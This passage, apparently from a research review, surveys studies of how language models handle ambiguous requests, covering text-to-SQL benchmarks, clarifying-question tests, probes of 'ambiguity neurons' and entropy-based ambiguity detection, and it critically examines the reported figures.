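Saparina and Lapata also asked the first model to review its own list, remove bad readings and add missing ones. Full coverage on AMBROSIA fell from 16.9 to 5.9 percent, because the model removed valid readings.

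Full coverage doesn't penalise wrong extra readings. When Saparina and Lapata retrained the infilling model on part of AMBROSIA, the method reached a full coverage of 30.5 percent on a smaller test set, but only 26.3 percent of the queries it returned were correct. They argue that users can ignore irrelevant readings, but this is easier with two extra tables than with a list of proposed deletions.

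### Training a model to return several readings

The method above needs several models and training data with written-out readings. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) instead trained one small model, Qwen3 4B, to give up to five readings in one response, each with its own answer. They call the result IntentRL because they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

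The reward depends on whether the training question is ambiguous. For SQL, the two rewards are:

Ambiguous question: valid answers found ÷ all valid answers

Unambiguous question: valid answers found ÷ all answers given

If a question has two valid answers and the model returns both plus a wrong one, it still gets the full reward of 1. If a question has one valid answer and the model returns it with two wrong ones, the reward is 1/3. The model isn't told whether a question has one valid answer or several, so it can't earn high rewards by always giving one answer or always giving five.

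The next table shows full coverage in percent. The AMBROSIA column covers 131 ambiguous questions kept out of training. None of these models was trained on AmbiQT.

| Model or method | Trained on AMBROSIA | AMBROSIA | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B with a prompt | no | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 235B with a prompt | no | 18.3 | 38.2 |
| Infilling | yes | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 4B trained to copy correct answers | yes | 58.8 | 9.1 |
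| IntentRL (Qwen3 4B trained with rewards) | yes | 74.1 | 49.1 |

With only 131 questions, IntentRL's true rate on AMBROSIA could plausibly be anywhere from about 66 to 81 percent, but even the low end is far above the rate for the much larger model with a prompt. The version of Qwen3 235B that reasons at length before answering covered only 12.2 percent, so size and time to reason didn't make up for the lack of IntentRL's training.

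IntentRL was trained on about a thousand ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA, which follow the same few patterns as the test questions. That makes the AmbiQT result more important. The model trained to copy correct answers dropped to 9.1 percent on AmbiQT, so it had mainly learned AMBROSIA's patterns, while IntentRL still covered nearly half of the questions. But AmbiQT's ambiguities resemble AMBROSIA's vague category, so the result doesn't show that IntentRL would handle new kinds of scope or attachment ambiguity.

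The rewards apply only to the answers, so the stated readings could have become meaningless. Three people checked 92 pairs, each made up of a reading and its answer, from 30 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions. They judged that the reading fitted the answer about 92 percent of the time. Some readings were still not very useful because they only paraphrased the ambiguous question.

It is less clear how often IntentRL offers invalid readings. Saparina and Lapata report a precision of 74.7 percent on unambiguous questions. Yin and colleagues ran the model on 440 AMBROSIA questions, 309 of them unambiguous, and it returned more results than there were valid readings for 336 of the 440. Only 131 questions were ambiguous, so at least 205 of those 336 were unambiguous. If each different result counts once, average precision on the 309 unambiguous questions can't exceed about 67 percent, so the two groups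 must have run or scored the model differently. Either way, users would often see a choice they don't need.

Yin and colleagues' own method reduces such surpluses without any training. They prompt a model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their main test) to state the most likely reading of a request, then to look for a different reading that the words also support. A program runs a query for each reading and keeps both only if the results differ. For "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", applying the price to both gives two rows, and applying it only to the wellness programs gives six. The system then shows the user both readings with their results and asks which one they meant.

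This method returned exactly the right set of results for 49 percent of the 440 questions, compared with 20 percent for IntentRL. Most of the questions have only one reading, so the score largely reflects how well a system avoids adding readings to clear questions. The method took about 40 seconds per question.

An agent could use the same check before a deletion. It could list the files that each reading of "delete the old logs and backups" would remove, and bring up the ambiguity only if the lists differ. This would be less reliable for a standing instruction such as "delete the old logs and backups every night", because both readings might select the same files today and different ones next month.

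### Results with current models

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested four much newer models on AMBROSIA: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. When a model missed a reading, they gave it an unambiguous version of the request with only that reading. The models then wrote the correct query for 49 to 66 percent of the missed readings, so these were within their ability, but faulty queries remain a real part of the problem.

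Xu and colleagues then looked only at questions for which a model had answered every unambiguous version correctly. The models still returned all the readings for only 12 to 28 percent of the ambiguous questions. This is better than the 2024 results, but poor query writing cannot explain these failures.

In a further test, they compared three ways of prompting on 90 ambiguous and 60 unambiguous questions. The first was AMBROSIA's original prompt. The second listed the readings and answered each one separately, as *Disambiguate First Parse Later* does. The third, their own method, first decided whether the request was ambiguous. Precision here is the share of returned queries that were correct for unambiguous questions. All figures are percentages.

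| Method | Sonnet 5.5: full coverage | Sonnet 5.5: precision | GPT-6 Sol: full coverage | GPT-6 Sol: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBROSIA's prompt | 29 | 49 | 20 | 61 |
| List, then answer each | 33 | 47 | 60 | 44 |
| Decide, then answer each | 36 | 63 | 41 | 67 |

Listing the readings first tripled GPT-6 Sol's full coverage but hardly changed Sonnet's. With 90 questions, the differences between Sonnet's three coverage scores could be chance. GPT-6 Sol's higher coverage came with more wrong queries on clear questions. The initial decision prevented most of these additional errors but also reduced coverage.

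Xu and colleagues built a second test around requests that leave open how to calculate the answer. One request is for "the average rental price per day" of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. Most of these choices are closer to underspecification than to lexical or structural ambiguity, but the design is useful because each of the 204 sets contains an open request and two specific ones that differ from it only by stating which choice to make.

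The models answered 80 to 98 percent of the specific requests correctly. When a model could answer both specific requests, the rate at which it returned both results for the open request was 58 percent for Sonnet 5.5, 48 percent for GPT-6 Sol, 31 percent for Haiku 4.5 and 15 percent for GPT-6 Luna. The prompt explicitly asked for the assumptions behind the answer and for queries for any other supported reading. With an ordinary prompt, models may well be more likely to choose one reading without saying so.

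These models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling a settled choice open. Each did so at most once in 204 responses to the specific requests. The smaller models that said "yes" to nearly every question about ambiguity did much worse, though on a different task.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is much less effective than asking it about other readings. Xu and colleagues had each model answer 55 open requests five times each, with SQL alone. No model's five answers included both results for more than 14 of the requests. With the fuller prompt, a single response from Sonnet included both for 34.

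Ordinary benchmarks can't reveal this problem because they accept only one answer per question. For example, a question in BIRD, a standard set of database questions, asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. BIRD's reference query counts transactions and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. Xu and colleagues examined 79 BIRD questions with two valid answers of this kind. The four models scored 25 percent when only BIRD's reference answer counted as correct and 57 percent when either answer did.

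Listing the readings as separate requests can introduce new errors when the request is long. With Sonnet, the listing method covered both results for only 10 of 111 detailed open requests, while a single prompt covered 64. The rewritten requests usually preserved the choice between readings but lost something else, such as a formula or an output column. Across 363 readings and all four models, keeping the original wording and adding one clause gave the correct result 80.7 percent of the time, 8.5 percentage points more than a full rewrite. For example, a system would keep "delete the old logs and backups" and add "'old' applies only to the logs".

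## Do models ask when a request is ambiguous?

In the database tests, researchers told models to return a query for every reading. Users rarely ask for this. Someone who types "delete the old logs and backups" gives no hint that the request has two readings, so the model has to notice them and decide whether to ask a clarifying question. Researchers have mostly studied that decision with factual questions, many of which come from a single dataset.

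### Where the test questions come from

For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had workers search Wikipedia for every answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. For example, the answer to when the first Harry Potter film came out is 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the general release. The workers also wrote a slightly changed version of the question for each answer. More than half of the questions set aside for evaluation had several answers.

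Few of these questions have a lexical or structural ambiguity. In a sample of 100, the most common problem was an unclear event (39 percent). For example, a question about a television couple's wedding could mean the informal one or the legal one. Other questions didn't specify a property, a date or the kind of answer wanted. The category closest to lexical ambiguity is an unclear person or thing (23 percent), as with two American football players named Clay Matthews. None of the six categories covers attachment or scope.

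Many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA only become apparent after research, and workers who searched independently often found different sets of answers. A model that answers such a question without asking for clarification may be doing what most people would do. Min and colleagues also decided against clarifying questions because they prolong the user's search, which a full set of answers would end. A question labeled "ambiguous" in AmbigQA therefore has several answers, but a good assistant would not necessarily ask about it. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) later supplied clarifying questions for 5,653 ambiguous questions. InstructGPT drafted the clarifying questions, and people revised them where necessary.

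### Judging a question and answering it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie sampled 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and tested ten models in three settings. The models answered the questions in the first setting and judged whether each question was ambiguous in the second. In the third, GPT-5-nano recorded whether each response from the first setting contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

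Eight of the ten models labeled 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. When answering the same questions, no model asked for clarification in more than 4.9 percent of its responses. The table gives percentages for six of the models. The last two columns come from a second run in which the models also received Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous | Asked: clear | Asked with passages: ambiguous | Asked with passages: clear |
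|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o, for example, labelled about 460 of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only three of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity but usually don't point it out, and they suspect that training rewards direct answers.

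With the passages, average accuracy rose from 54 to 67 percent on clear questions and from 46 to 55 percent on ambiguous ones. But most of the models that had asked any clarifying questions now asked fewer. Su and Cardie think that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable, instead of checking them for a second answer. If the same happens with instructions, an agent that has just listed the files in a folder would be less likely to ask which backups the user meant, even though the list can't show that.

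Asking less was partly an improvement, however, because Haiku's remaining requests for clarification were better targeted. Without passages, it asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. With passages, it asked on about 2.4 percent of the ambiguous questions and 0.5 percent of the clear ones.

### How large is the gap?

The 60 to 80 percent figure overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B labelled clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones. When accuracy on the two kinds of question is weighted equally, the ten models scored between 51 and 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. The judging prompt may have encouraged false alarms, since it listed several ways a question could be ambiguous, including lacking context or applying to different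 time periods.

If GPT-4o had asked for clarification every time it labeled a question ambiguous, it would have done so for about 725 of the 1,000 questions, including about 263 that were clear. Many users would probably prefer a model that answers without asking.

The models' explanations differed from people's too. Models attributed ambiguity to a shared name more often than people did, and less often to an unstated level of detail, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a battle. Su and Cardie call the second kind "scope", which differs from scope ambiguity in linguistics. They group lexical and syntactic ambiguity with translation problems in one category, and don't report how often models asked about that category.

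The low asking rates also depend on the task, since Su and Cardie told the models to answer. A response that gives both dates for the Harry Potter film would count as a direct answer, although it serves the user better than a clarifying question would. So the rates don't measure how often the models chose one interpretation without saying so.

GPT-5-nano's labels are not fully consistent either. For the ambiguous questions without passages, it recorded that GPT-4.1 answered 99.5 percent, refused none and asked a clarifying question about 0.3 percent. It should therefore have labeled at least 99 percent of the responses as answers with nothing else, but it gave only 91.7 percent that label. This gap is larger than any asking rate in the table. Still, even a true asking rate of 10 percent would be far below the rate at which most of the models called these questions ambiguous.

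Another result suggests that the habit of answering is hard to change. An appendix table gives accuracy for a setting named "refuse if ambiguous", which the paper doesn't explain. In that setting, GPT-4.1 still answered 52.0 percent of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 53.2 percent normally. If it had refused every question it had judged ambiguous, its accuracy would have been at most 24.5 percent, so if the setting told it to refuse ambiguous questions, it mostly didn't. The same table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, while the rest of the paper lists the 3.5 versions, so it is unclear which Claude models Su and Cardie tested. Either way, all ten models predate the current generation.

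### Answer or ask

An earlier benchmark explicitly gave models the option of asking. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, assembled about 12,000 queries, partly from AmbigQA, and sorted them into eight categories:

- Two categories cover conflicts with what the model knows or can infer: names it has never met, and examples that fit more than one rule.
- Two cover language: words or names with several meanings, and pronouns that could refer to more than one person.
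- Four cover missing details, which the researchers label who, when, where and what.

An example of lexical ambiguity is "Tell me about the source of Nile", which may be about the river or a board game. Zhang and colleagues left out syntactic ambiguity because they considered it uncommon in information retrieval.

The basic prompt told the model to answer the question or ask a clarifying question, and to begin with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". The few-shot version added two solved examples, one ambiguous and one clear. In the chain-of-thought version, the model had to analyse the query for ambiguity before responding. The table gives the percentage of queries for which each model chose correctly between answering and asking.

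| Prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Llama 2 70B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54.3 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | 57.4 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Few-shot | 51.7 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| Few-shot and chain-of-thought | 53.6 | 54.9 | 53.5 |

The test set was roughly balanced, so a model that always asked would have scored about 50 percent. With the basic prompt, the small models came close to always asking, treating most clear queries as ambiguous. Solved examples made ChatGPT worse until the prompt contained about 12. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helped a little, but it made the smaller Llama 2 13B badly overconfident. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 28 to 45 percentage points, while ChatGPT's shrank from 30 to 16.

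Chain-of-thought had a much larger effect on ambiguous words, raising ChatGPT's accuracy on lexical queries from 53.5 to 74.0 percent. Half of those queries were ambiguous, so asking more or less often can't alone explain the gain. For pronouns, accuracy stayed at about 54 percent.

Accuracy also rose in the four categories of missing details, from about 50 to 64 percent, because ChatGPT asked fewer questions and four in five of those queries were clear. It got no better at telling which queries needed a question. Its accuracy and F1 scores together imply that, with the basic prompt, it asked for clarification on roughly 54 percent of the clear queries and 62 to 78 percent of the ambiguous ones, depending on the category. With chain-of-thought, those rates fell to roughly 27 percent and 24 to 36 percent.

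Human raters found only about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful. When given "What is the impact of being thrown?", where "thrown" can mean tossed through the air or confused, ChatGPT asked, "Being thrown in what context or situation?" A user who hasn't noticed the second meaning would have trouble answering that. The reference question names both meanings, as "All the backups, or only the old ones?" does for the logs instruction.

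### Write the code or ask one question

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on instructions. Its opening example, "Output the square of A + B", is structurally ambiguous. It can mean (A + B)² or A² + B, which give 49 and 13 when A is 3 and B is 4. But the benchmark mostly tests underspecification, because each of its 419 tasks is a programming problem with one to three pieces of necessary information deleted.

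The test works as follows:

1. The model receives the incomplete task. Its prompt says to ask exactly one clarifying question if it finds an ambiguity, and otherwise to return the final code.
2. If it asks, GPT-4o checks whether the question matches one that the researchers had written for a deleted detail.
3. A matching question gets the deleted information as its answer. For any other question, the model learns that there is no ambiguity on that point.
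4. This repeats until the model writes code or reaches six rounds. Hidden tests then check the code.

The tasks needed an average of about 1.65 questions each. The table shows how many the models asked and the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests. "Full task" means the model received the original problem with nothing deleted.

| Model | Questions per task | Question score | Passed, incomplete task | Passed, full task |
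|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 34.3 | 50.0 |

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 questions per task, so it must have written code without asking anything in at least 71 percent of the tasks. Turning on reasoning made it ask slightly fewer questions. Gemini asked more questions than the tasks required, but many of them weren't about the deleted details.

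The question score rewards a model for asking about the deleted details early:

score = Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ÷ the highest possible sum for that number of questions

Here hᵢ is 1 if the model's ith question asks for a deleted detail that it hasn't yet asked about, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task lacks two details, and the model asks one irrelevant question followed by a useful one. Its sum is 0 + 0.63, while two useful questions would have given 1 + 0.63, so its score is 0.63/1.63, or about 0.39. But a model that asks one useful question and then stops gets a perfect 1, because its sum is divided by the highest possible sum for one question. The score can therefore overrate models that stop too soon, but even so, none of them scored above 0.30.

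The success rate fell quickly as tasks left out more details. When a task lacked one detail, the best model (DeepSeek) asked about it 30 percent of the time. When a task lacked two, the best model (Gemini) asked about both 8 percent of the time. When a task lacked three, hardly any model ever found them all.

How often models asked also depended on the kind of detail that was missing. DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4o each asked about missing units in 66.7 percent of cases and about missing rules for numerical precision in every case. No model asked about more than 12.5 percent of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. Fang and colleagues compared five models by category, and three of them never asked about missing information on the order of operations. Some of these categories are probably very small, since DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4o had identical scores on both units and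 precision. Terminology is the category closest to lexical ambiguity, but it includes terms and symbols whose definitions the researchers had deleted as well as words with several meanings.

It isn't always clear that the models should have asked. In one published failure, the task describes a stack of 100 cards, and the researchers deleted a sentence stating that the stack never runs out. The model's program began with an empty stack, which contradicts the remaining text. In another, they deleted a worked example, but the task was still to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The model's program turned "ABC" into "ABCCBA", although "ABCBA" is shorter. Following the wording more closely would have prevented both mistakes, with no need for a question.

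All 419 tasks had something missing, so the benchmark also can't show how often these models would interrupt a user whose instructions were complete.

### People and models in conversation

NeuronFeed's *MIT researchers expose AI models struggle with ambiguous user requests* credits MIT with a study in which models identified what users wanted only 22 to 32 percent of the time. The study is *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), and its title page lists Stanford University. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of making decisions without seeing the whole situation. Here, the model has access to the conversation but not to the task the user has in mind.

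Dai and colleagues had a language model play the user. This simulated user knows the full task but starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" when the task involves a particular toy excavator. The model being tested can talk with the user for up to 15 turns and decides when to stop talking and start the task. In a separate conversation, it ranks 15 candidate tasks and succeeds if it puts the right one first. Guessing would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

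With the vaguest requests, the 14 models succeeded an average of 22 percent of the time in shopping, 28 percent in professional work and 32 percent in tasks on a computer's command line. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Individual results varied widely, with Gemini 3.1 Pro identifying 61 percent of the command-line tasks but only 14 percent of the products.

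People succeeded 48 percent of the time, but this figure is not directly comparable with the 22 to 32 percent because it comes from 50 conversations about five products, in which the shopping requests gave more detail to begin with. On the same products, the median model succeeded about 25 percent of the time and the best, GLM-5.1, 37 percent. The margins of error are wide enough that people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be chance, though their lead over the median model is less likely to be. Results also varied by product. Several models always identified the right dog treats, while people did so two-thirds of the time, but most models almost never identified the right antacid.

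In a follow-up experiment, Dai and colleagues had the models rank the candidates again, this time using transcripts of the people's conversations. The median success rate rose to 49.5 percent, about the same as the people's. The models could draw the right conclusion from a good conversation, so the people's advantage came from getting necessary information that the models had not obtained in their own conversations.

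Longer conversations alone were not enough to identify the right product. With the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 usually stopped after one or two turns and Qwen3.5 9B after six to eight, but their success rates were similarly low, at 13 and 16 percent.

These requests are vague or underspecified rather than lexically or structurally ambiguous, which probably makes them harder to clarify. One question with two possible answers would clarify "Delete the old logs and backups", while "something to keep him busy" leaves almost everything unspecified. The result is more relevant to how well models ask than to whether they would detect a second reading.

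### What each prompt invites

The four tests give models very different reasons to ask.

| Test | What the model had to do | What models did |
|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | Answer the question | Asked about 0.2 to 4.9 percent of ambiguous questions |
| Zhang and colleagues, basic prompt | Either answer or ask | Small models treated most queries as ambiguous, including clear ones |
| Fang and colleagues | Ask one question if anything is ambiguous, otherwise write code | Asked 0.2 to 2.2 questions per task, when 1.65 were needed |
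| Dai and colleagues | Talk with the user, then commit to a task | Stopped after about 1 to 8 turns, usually with the wrong task |

The rows differ in models, tasks and units, so their figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-3.5 allows the closest comparison, because it took both of the first two tests and many of the questions in each came from AmbigQA. When its task was to answer, it asked for clarification on about 0.2 percent of the ambiguous questions and none of the clear ones. When the prompt offered a choice between answering and asking, it asked for clarification on well over half of the queries with missing details and roughly half of the clear queries in the same group. The tests may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

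The choice in the prompt therefore had a large effect on how often GPT-3.5 asked, but did little to help it ask at the right time. Adding "ask if anything is unclear" to a standing prompt may lead to many more questions about clear instructions. A more specific instruction, such as "before deleting anything, check whether the request could cover a different set of files", might work better, but none of the four studies tested that kind of wording.

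Inviting models to ask questions doesn't work equally well for all of them. In most of Fang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code without asking any questions, although its prompt told it to ask whenever it found an ambiguity. It may have missed the ambiguities, or noticed some and judged its own guess good enough. Unlike Su and Cardie, Fang and colleagues didn't ask the models to judge the same tasks separately, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

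Newer models still have trouble when they can ask for clarification but get no hint that they might need to. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, the best of eleven recent models completed 43.1 percent of a set of ambiguous search tasks under those conditions. The eleven included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

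## Can ambiguity be detected from a model's internal states or its answers?

If a model doesn't ask for clarification on its own, a separate program could flag ambiguous requests and tell it to ask. Some detectors read the numbers the model computes as it processes a request. Others compare the answers it gives when it receives the same request several times.

### Reading ambiguity off a few numbers

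In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Duan and colleagues trained linear probes to detect ambiguity from the internal states of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. (This is a different group from the one behind CLAMBER.) Linear probes are the kind of simple classifier that Karamolegkou and colleagues used on variants of the telescope sentence.

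Zhang and colleagues took the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at the 14th layer and averaged them over the whole question to get a single list, h̄. The probe then calculates

P(ambiguous) = σ(w·h̄ + b)

Here w·h̄ multiplies each number in h̄ by its own weight and adds the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, so the model itself stays the same.

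The questions came from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on a time or place. Each ambiguous question was paired with a clear version that filled in the missing detail. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" The probes were trained on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions and tested on another 1,000 of each.

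The researchers added random noise to the numbers with the largest weights to find out which ones mattered. Disturbing one number was enough to ruin the probe for Mistral and Gemma, and three for Llama. The researchers call the positions of these numbers "ambiguity-encoding neurons". The positions were the same for both datasets, and probes that used only them did nearly as well as the full ones.

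The researchers also tested whether changing these numbers changes what a model does. For each dataset, they took 500 ambiguous questions that the model had answered directly and steered the model on them, adding a fixed amount to some of its internal numbers as it ran. They had GPT-4.1 judge whether the steered model abstained, by refusing or by asking for clarification. The table gives percentages, and its steering results are for AmbigQA.

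| Model | Ambiguity neurons | Probe accuracy, AmbigQA | Probe accuracy, SituatedQA | Abstained after steering those neurons | Abstained after steering all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 18.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 13.2 | 53.6 |

Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer 17 to 56 percent of the questions on which they had previously abstained.

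### Ambiguity or length?

These accuracies are surprisingly high, given that models did little better than guessing when Su and Cardie asked them directly whether AmbigQA questions were ambiguous. Many of AmbigQA's ambiguities show up only after a search, yet Zhang and colleagues found that probe accuracy levels off before the fifth layer. In Gemma, a single number was enough for over 90 percent accuracy by the second layer.

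The two tests used different kinds of clear questions, though. Su and Cardie's had only one answer to begin with, while Zhang and colleagues' were rewrites of ambiguous questions. Such rewrites are usually longer, so the probes may have partly measured length, which the main experiments don't control for. Wu and colleagues' small classifier may also have partly measured length.

The position of Mistral's single ambiguity neuron is a specific reason to suspect length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few positions in a model's lists hold enormous values on certain tokens, especially the first, and that these values hardly change with the input. In one model, the largest reached 7,000, where a typical value was 0.3. In Mistral 7B, these values are at position 2070, the same position where Zhang and colleagues found the ambiguity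 neuron in a later version of the model.

Averaging over tokens would turn such a spike into a measure of length. Suppose the first token has a value of 240 at that position and the others have values near zero. Counting each word as one token, the average is about 240/6 = 40 for the six-word question about the president in 1989 and 240/8 = 30 for the eight-word version with "in Russia". Any other two words with values near zero would lower the average by about the same amount, whatever they meant.

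Other work on these spikes fits this account. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that in nearly all the models it examined, over 98 percent of the vocabulary produces a spike when placed first. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that in Mistral 7B, a special marker at the start of the input always has the spike, and in the same positions. The spikes also appear within the first few layers, about where the probes become accurate.

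Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues mention this connection, so it is a conjecture. Length alone may not be enough to reach 93 percent accuracy, because some ambiguous questions are longer than the clear versions of other questions. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B also have massive activations, but someone would have to check whether these occur at the same positions as those models' ambiguity neurons.

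The length explanation is also compatible with two results that seem to count against it. Probes trained on one dataset worked on the other, but in both datasets the clear questions are rewrites with added details. Probes also classed 89 to 98 percent of 1,000 questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA as clear, but quiz questions are often long. A better test would add words that leave the ambiguity in place, as in "Who was the president in 1989, according to historians?", and check whether the probe still classifies the question as ambiguous.

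### Does the model use the signal?

Even if the probes detect ambiguity, the model may not use that information. Without steering, the models answered all 500 ambiguous test questions directly, although the probes recognise most questions of this kind. For Mistral and Gemma, the signal may not exist in a form the model could use, because the researchers, not the model, calculated the average over the whole question.

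Steering is a stronger test than probing because it intervenes in the model, but it doesn't show that the neurons represent ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues derived the steering direction by comparing ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with clear questions it had answered, so the two groups differ in the model's response as well as in ambiguity. Adding this direction might therefore make a model more likely to refuse any question, even a clear one.

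Steering the model on unambiguous questions would help settle whether the neurons are related to ambiguity or to refusal. If the model refused those questions as often as it refused ambiguous ones, the neurons would have more to do with refusal. The side-effect tests don't cover this because the intended system steers the model only after a probe has classified a question as ambiguous.

Steering massive activations is also risky. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set them to zero in many models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. One was the Mistral version that Zhang and colleagues used, before its chat training. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 5 before the change and 26 million after. Changing position 2070 can evidently alter almost anything the model does, so a change in how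 often it refuses is weak evidence of what that number represents.

When Owen and colleagues instead fixed the massive activations at their average values, perplexity stayed at 5. The model depends on these values being large but does not seem to use their small variations, at least for predicting ordinary text. If the ambiguity signal consists of such variations, removing it might not change the model's behavior. Researchers could test this by replacing the values for an ambiguous question with those from its clear rewrite and checking whether the model becomes less likely to ask for clarification.

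The probes also provide little evidence about lexical or structural ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues define the signal as whether a question is underspecified or lacks context, and most of their examples omit a time, a place or the name of a league. A detector trained on these examples might flag the missing date in "schedule the logs for deletion" but fail to detect that "delete the old logs and backups" has two readings.

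### Two kinds of disagreement

A detector that relies on sampling doesn't need access to the model's internals. It puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and groups answers that mean the same thing. The spread of the answers is their entropy:

H(Y|x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

Here x is the question and p(y|x) is the share of answers with meaning y. The entropy is 0 bits if all the answers agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings.

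Answers can also differ because the model can't work out the right one. "Is the billionth decimal digit of pi odd or even?" is clear, but a model without a calculator might answer "odd" half the time. "Output the square of A + B", with A = 3 and B = 4, is easy but ambiguous, and a model that takes each reading half the time will answer 49 or 13. The answers have one bit of entropy in both cases, but only the second request calls for a clarifying question.

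The difference becomes visible once somebody clarifies the request. If C is the clarification, the entropy splits into two parts:

H(Y|x) = I(Y;C|x) + E[H(Y|x,C)]

The last term is the average entropy that remains after clarification. The term I(Y;C|x), called mutual information, is the amount that clarification removes.

| | Digit of pi | Square of A + B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 50% odd, 50% even | 50% 49, 50% 13 |
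| Total entropy, H(Y\|x) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy left after clarification, E[H(Y\|x,C)] | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Entropy due to ambiguity, I(Y;C\|x) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Defining "decimal digit" as a digit after the decimal point doesn't help the model with pi, but telling it whether to add before squaring fully clarifies the other request.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this equation into a method in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. A model first writes a set of clarifications. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "'This country' refers to the US". The method appends each clarification to the question and pools the resulting answers. It then measures how much the pooled answers disagree and subtracts the disagreement among answers given under the same clarification. The score that Lee, Yoon and Lee applied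 to AmbiEnt in 2026 is based on the same subtraction.

The idea reverses an older technique, which keeps the question fixed and compares several differently trained models. Training many large language models costs too much, so Hou and colleagues tried a substitute on AmbigQA, giving ChatGPT different worked examples in the prompt. This substitute gave ambiguous and clear questions nearly the same ambiguity scores. They report that varying the clarifications instead gives accurate estimates on several tasks.

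Hou and colleagues treat their second term as a measure of the model's ignorance only under the assumption that the data has no source of uncertainty besides ambiguity. The question "Will this fair coin land heads?" has only one reading and the model lacks no knowledge, but one bit of uncertainty remains after any clarification.

The first term depends on good clarifications. If a model is uncertain who wrote a novel and adds an author's name to the question as a clarification, the answers will match whichever name was added, and the method will count the model's lack of knowledge as ambiguity in the question. If the clarifications cover only one reading, the method will miss the ambiguity.

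### What sampling can't see

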